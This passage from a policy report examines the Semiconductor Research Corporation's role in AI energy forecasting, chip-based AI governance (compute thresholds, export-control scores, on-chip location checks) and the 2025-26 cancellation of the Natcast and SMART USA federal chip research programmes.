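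Even the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) now takes its energy figures from sources other than SRC. SIA's *Grand Challenge R&D Priorities for U.S. Government Semiconductor Investments* (2025) cites the consultancy PwC and the International Energy Agency for its estimate that the world's data centres will use more than 160 GW of power by 2030. A constant draw of 160 GW would come to about 1,400 terawatt-hours a year, a third of what SRC's trend gives for general-purpose computing in 2030.

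### The 2025 roadmap and AI

SIA's chief technology officers do cite SRC in the same document, but for a different point. They credit the 2025 MAPT Roadmap with showing that AI workloads have gone "from emerging to dominant" in both data centres and edge computing (devices such as phones and cars). This describes what chips are used for but gives forecasters no number to use. SRC did not mention AI when it announced the new edition.

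The Semiconductor Industry Association set the numerical targets for AI. The main one is to serve each user of a large language model 100 to 1,000 times as fast as the best present systems do, within a similar power budget. It covers only *inference*, the running of a finished model, for models with more than 500 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The document gives no date for meeting this target.

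SIA's officers think memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move from memory to the processor, now limits AI chips more than arithmetic does. A language model generates its answer one piece at a time, and for each piece the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory. The processor spends much of that time waiting, so speed rises in proportion to bandwidth. Present designs put the memory beside the processor, so the connections have to fit along the processor's edge, which engineers call the shoreline. Doubling a chip's width and height quadruples its area but only doubles its edge. Stacking memory on top would let bandwidth grow with the area, but it would also trap heat.

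The officers ask for more than ten times the memory bandwidth, more than ten times better connections between chips, and a further tenfold gain from doing some of the computing in or near the memory. Multiplied together, these gains would reach the 1,000-fold target only if each had its full effect on top of the others. That is optimistic, because faster memory and computing inside memory both reduce the same delay.

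The target does not imply a 100- to 1,000-fold gain in energy efficiency, because a system can answer each user much faster by serving fewer people at a time, and energy per answer then falls by far less than speed rises. Operators usually serve many users at once so that each read from memory serves all of them.

### Which inputs SRC could improve

SRC's most obvious contribution would be to forecasts of efficiency after 2030. EPRI extends past rates of improvement for five years, which is reasonable because the next generations of chips are already in design. Over 15 or 20 years, a forecaster needs a reason to expect the trend to continue, such as a new kind of transistor or memory that has worked in the laboratory and could go into mass production. SRC funds that research, and its members decide what to manufacture. A dated list of which technologies had met their targets and which had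 fallen behind schedule would be more useful to a forecaster than another projection of world energy use.

SRC's work could more readily improve forecasts of memory and packaging. Dean assumes that the capacity to make both will double each year, then divides that growth by 1.2 because the work is getting harder. Packaging is moving towards true three-dimensional stacks, and memory makers are going from 8 layers to 12 and then 16, which lowers the share of stacks that work. The 1.2 is a judgement, and a small change in it matters. Without it, chip output would double each year instead of growing 1.65-fold, and would be almost 80% higher after three years. The engineers who worked on the MAPT Roadmap's packaging chapters are well placed to improve on Dean's guess.

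They could say much less about how many packaging lines TSMC will build, since that depends on orders and on how long the company expects demand to last. SRC also has no special knowledge of how much investors will spend on AI or how quickly utilities will connect new data centres. Those inputs largely determine the forecasts to 2030.

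## Chip security, federal research programmes and the governance of AI compute

Governments can regulate AI through its hardware because the most powerful systems need huge numbers of chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. A government can count chips as they leave the factory, require a licence to export them and inspect the data centres that house them. Software is harder to control in these ways because anyone can copy it almost for free.

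SRC works on making chips more efficient, which would weaken some of these rules, and more secure, which could help enforce others.

### How efficiency changes the rules

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, so 2,900 of them would reach the threshold in 100 days. At EPRI's figure of 1,500 watts per chip, including cooling and networking, they would draw about 4.3 megawatts.

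| Hardware | Power needed to reach 10²⁵ operations in 100 days |
|---|---|
| H100s | 4.3 MW |
| After 5 years of 40% annual efficiency gains | 0.8 MW |
| After 10 years of 40% annual efficiency gains | 0.15 MW |
| If engineers met SRC's millionfold goal | about 4 watts |

A developer who crosses the threshold using efficient chips still has to obey the law. But the law would then apply to many more developers, and a regulator would struggle to find the small ones. Better training methods can instead bring a model under the threshold, because they let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations.

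Inspections based on power draw miss more computing every year. If a government inspected only data centres above 100 megawatts, a site just below the limit could do 5.4 times as much computing after five years of 40% annual gains in energy efficiency. The government could keep lowering the limit, but it would then have to inspect more data centres that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

Export controls usually look at the performance of each chip. The US rule of October 2023 scores a chip roughly as follows:

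score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The main threshold is 4,800, and an H100 scores about 15,800. The score multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so a chipmaker can't change the score simply by quoting a higher speed for shorter numbers. SRC's count of bit transitions would correct for bit length in a similar way.

The score does not include energy, however. If chips below the threshold become more efficient, a buyer can run more of them on the same power supply and make up for some of the missing performance. The score also leaves out memory bandwidth, which the Semiconductor Industry Association's technology officers consider a tighter limit on AI chips than arithmetic. The tenfold improvement in bandwidth they want would not change a chip's score. Nvidia's H20, designed for China under this rule, scored only about 2,400 but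 had more memory bandwidth than the H100.

A new kind of hardware could make the formula unusable. *MAPT* (Zhirnov, 2023) lists analog and quantum computing among the possible routes to a better compute trajectory. An analog processor computes with continuous voltages or currents, so there is no obvious number of bits to multiply by. Regulators would need another measure, and probably help from the engineers who built the machine.

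### What on-chip mechanisms need

An on-chip mechanism could let a regulator check a chip after its sale. The simplest proposal checks its location:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and keeps a record of the matching public key.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, to identify the chip, and measures how long the reply took.

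No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that whatever signed the number is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Network delays can make it seem farther away but never nearer. The check could therefore rule out a distant country but not identify a building.

A location check that relies on a chip's secret key works only if nobody can extract the key. An owner who extracted it could send the chip abroad and leave a copy of the key on a computer near the server that runs the check. Checking how someone uses a chip is harder still, because the chip would have to keep a reliable record of its work, and the regulator would have to interpret that record without learning the developer's trade secrets.

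SRC and SIA's Decadal Plan calls for research on secure hardware, trustworthy AI and new cryptography. Zhirnov's outline of the MAPT Roadmap includes a "Security and Privacy" group whose work spans the other subjects. Secure hardware is the most relevant research area, because checking a chip's location requires a protected key and software that the owner cannot alter. Supply-chain assurance would help show that a chip matches its design and contains no hidden circuit. Research on trustworthy AI mostly concerns how AI systems behave, so it is of little help in locating a chip.

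The main difference is that hardware security usually protects a chip's owner from outsiders, whereas an on-chip mechanism has to withstand the owner, who can take the chip apart in a laboratory and may have a government's help. Makers of games consoles face a milder version of this problem when they try to stop owners from running unauthorised software, and owners have repeatedly got around these restrictions.

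SRC has funded research on tampering. In 2014 it and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced nine university projects on secure chips, worth nearly $4 million in total. The projects were meant to improve security in general, though their results could be useful for governance. No evidence has been found that SRC funded a mechanism for enforcing rules on AI, or that a governance proposal credits SRC or the National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC) with funding one.

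The closest official link is in the law that created the NSTC. Congress told the centre to emphasise four technical areas, including measurement techniques for security and supply-chain verification, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. NIST also has an in-house project on 3D imaging of features beneath a chip's surface, partly for security. Inspectors might use such imaging to look for tampering, but they could not use it to trace where a chip went after its sale.

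US policy on location checks and exports moved in different directions in 2025. *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the Chip Security Act, a Senate bill from May, proposed location verification for advanced AI chips sold abroad, and that in August the White House made a deal to collect 15% of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from chip sales to China.

### SRC's ties to the NSTC

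SRC expected the new federal programmes to carry out its roadmap. In September 2022 Zhirnov listed three of them under "CHIPS Funding": the NSTC, a national programme for advanced packaging, and an "SRC Manufacturing Inst." The government did not choose SRC to run such an institute until more than two years later. By February 2023 the slide's label had changed to "Manufacturing USA Inst."

Zhirnov's slides also described a division of work in which SRC would concentrate on applied research, and the NSTC and the packaging programme would take the results through development and demonstration. NIST had a seat on the roadmap's executive committee and asked for an early version because it was "important for CHIPS planning". SRC was therefore well placed to influence the federal programmes, but the slides present SRC's view of how the work should be divided, not an agreement with the NSTC.

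SRC has no known formal tie to the NSTC. The parties to NIST's *NSTC Consortium Agreement* are the Departments of Commerce, Defense and Energy, the NSF, and Natcast, the nonprofit that ran the centre. Natcast did not mention SRC in its biographies of executives and trustees, and its *About the Technical Advisory Board* lists nobody as SRC staff. Natcast's *Browse All NSTC Members* describes a membership class that includes consortia, so SRC could have joined as an ordinary member, but it is unclear whether it did.

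SRC's members were much better represented. Of the eight companies that LaPedus names as SRC members, all but SK Hynix had someone on the NSTC's technical board, which advised on research priorities. Nvidia also had a seat.

SRC's closest personal tie was to the Commerce Department. Its chief executive, Todd Younkin, joined the department's Industrial Advisory Committee in December 2023. NIST's *Todd Younkin Steps Down from Department of Commerce’s Industrial Advisory Committee* (2025) announced his departure in May 2025. The committee advised on all the federal chip research programmes, including the NSTC. Several of the committee's former leaders went on to run Natcast, including Deirdre Hanford, its chief executive, and Michael Splinter, the chair of its trustees.

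### The end of Natcast

Commerce decided in 2023 that an independent nonprofit should operate the NSTC. It appointed a committee to select the board of that nonprofit, Natcast. The committee included Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, a think tank that studies AI policy among many other subjects. His role connects Natcast's origins to people who work on AI governance, but the committee did not set the research agenda.

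The Department of Commerce awarded Natcast $7.4 billion between November 2023 and January 2025. It gave a smaller figure, up to $6.3 billion, when it announced the long-term award to operate the centre. Natcast signed up 200 companies and universities and planned three research facilities, including an $825 million site in New York for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on chips.

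On 25 August 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, declared the agreement void. Lutnick (2025) relied on the Government Corporation Control Act, which requires an agency to have specific legal permission before it establishes a corporation that will act as an agency. The Justice Department had concluded that Congress gave no such permission, that Commerce had established Natcast, and that Natcast acted as an agency. As evidence that Commerce had established Natcast, Lutnick cited a 250-page guidebook that officials wrote for its founders. Natcast's bylaws were nearly identical to the draft in the guidebook, and its original name, SemiUS, came from the department's shortlist.

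The legal case was less clear-cut than Lutnick's letter suggests. The Justice Department had earlier told Commerce informally that the plan complied with the Act, then decided its reasoning had been wrong. Its opinion is the executive branch's reading of the law, not a court ruling. Lutnick also stressed that officials signed the agreement on 16 January 2025, days before the change of president. But Natcast (2025) told its members it had signed a long-term agreement in April 2024, so the arrangement was already months old.

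Natcast's reply dealt mainly with accountability. It said that Commerce reviewed its work every week, approved its operating budget and had to approve the release of money for major projects. An outside auditor had given its accounts an unmodified opinion, meaning that it found them fairly presented. These points partly answer Lutnick, whom the Department of Commerce quoted calling Natcast a "semiconductor slush fund", although an audit of accounts does not show whether an organisation spent its money well. They do not answer the legal argument, since closer supervision by Commerce makes it easier to argue that Natcast was acting as part of the government.

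Officials and trustees who spoke anonymously to Zhang also disagreed about whether Commerce had too much or too little control over Natcast. Work had slowed before August because the new leadership was not approving research awards or facilities.

Natcast laid off its staff and shut down in September 2025. Commerce got back most of the money it had paid out, but $64.1 million had gone to third parties for costs such as leases. Plans for all three research facilities also ended.

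### A centre inside the Commerce Department

In September 2025 the US Department of Commerce opened a single competition for chip research funding. NIST staff described a "venture capital-style approach" and urged applicants to propose a financial return for taxpayers. Proposals must seek at least $10 million, more than twice what the Purdue team received from SRC.

Commerce published a new charter for the NSTC in April 2026, under which the department will run the centre itself. GAO found that the department still lacked a detailed plan for doing so. The law calls for a public-private consortium that includes the Department of Energy and the NSF, and for collaboration with the Defense Department. As of May 2026, Commerce officials had not approached any of these three agencies about the new centre.

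Research on chip security is still eligible for funding, since the competition covers all four technical areas that Congress named. But the new approach may suit this research badly. A company can sell a faster chip to thousands of customers, whereas the main customer for a location check might be a regulator, and chip buyers have little reason to pay more for a feature that restricts them.

By mid-July 2026 Commerce had made three final awards, worth $900 million in total. They went to xLight for a new light source for lithography, SandboxAQ for using AI to find chipmaking materials, and I-Pulse for chips that survive harsh conditions. It had also made nine preliminary awards for quantum computing, worth about $2 billion. GAO noted that Commerce had not publicly explained how, if at all, these awards fit the programmes Congress created. On 29 July the department announced seven more preliminary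 awards, worth $874 million, for the compute supply chain.

### SMART USA

SRC did have a formal role in another federal programme. In January 2025 the Commerce Department gave $285 million to an SRC affiliate to set up SMART USA, an institute for digital twins in chip manufacturing. The affiliate's full name, according to NIST's *Semiconductor Research Corporation Manufacturing Consortium Corporation (SRC)*, was almost the same as its parent's. Money from other sources was to bring the total investment above $1 billion.

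Digital twins let engineers test a change to a production line before they risk wafers on it. The institute aimed to cut US chip development and manufacturing costs by more than 40% within five years and to train over 110,000 people, according to the Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Awards Semiconductor Research Corporation Manufacturing Consortium Corporation $285M*.

None of the institute's stated aims concerned AI regulation. It could have affected AI compute by making chips cheaper, but the effect would probably have been small at first, because TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan and Nvidia charges far more for its chips than they cost to manufacture.

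SMART USA chose a board, registered more than 100 members and invited proposals for three rounds of projects. Commerce terminated the award in December 2025 "for convenience", a standard term that lets the government end an agreement without alleging a breach. The institute's spokesperson told Plant Services that the government had said the institute was meeting all its performance targets (*$285 million in federal CHIPS Act funding cancelled for Durham-based Smart USA*). Commerce officials told GAO that the award did not match the administration's priorities. By then the department had paid out $17.3 million, about 6% of the total.

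In a letter to NIST, House Science Committee Democrats (2025) called the decision "arbitrary and capricious". Zoe Lofgren and Haley Stevens argued that SRC had won a fair competition and that companies would hesitate to work with an agency that abandons its commitments. They also thought the venture-capital model would attract start-ups but put off established chipmakers, which are less willing to trade equity or intellectual property for government money. They asked NIST for its specific reasons and any analysis it had done of the risks.

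The institute closed in February 2026. GAO adds that "SRC laid off over two-thirds of its employees", but it is unclear whether "SRC" here refers to the whole consortium or only the institute. GAO uses "SRC" for the parent, while NIST's award page uses it for the affiliate that received the money. SRC was still starting new university research in 2026, so at least the parent organisation survived.

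GAO says Commerce cancelled $7.8 billion in research awards, out of $11 billion that Congress had provided. Awards to Natcast and SMART USA account for nearly all of the cancelled amount. GAO recommended that Commerce produce plans and timelines for the NSTC and the advisory committee, and either go ahead with its remaining packaging awards or plan a replacement. Commerce agreed, and GAO set a deadline of August 2027.

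GAO made no recommendation about SMART USA. Lofgren and Stevens had written that Congress provided money for at least one institute of this kind, and they asked how Commerce would meet its obligations. GAO reads the law as allowing up to three such institutes but not requiring any. Commerce must still establish an NSTC, but under GAO's reading it does not have to replace the institute that SRC ran.
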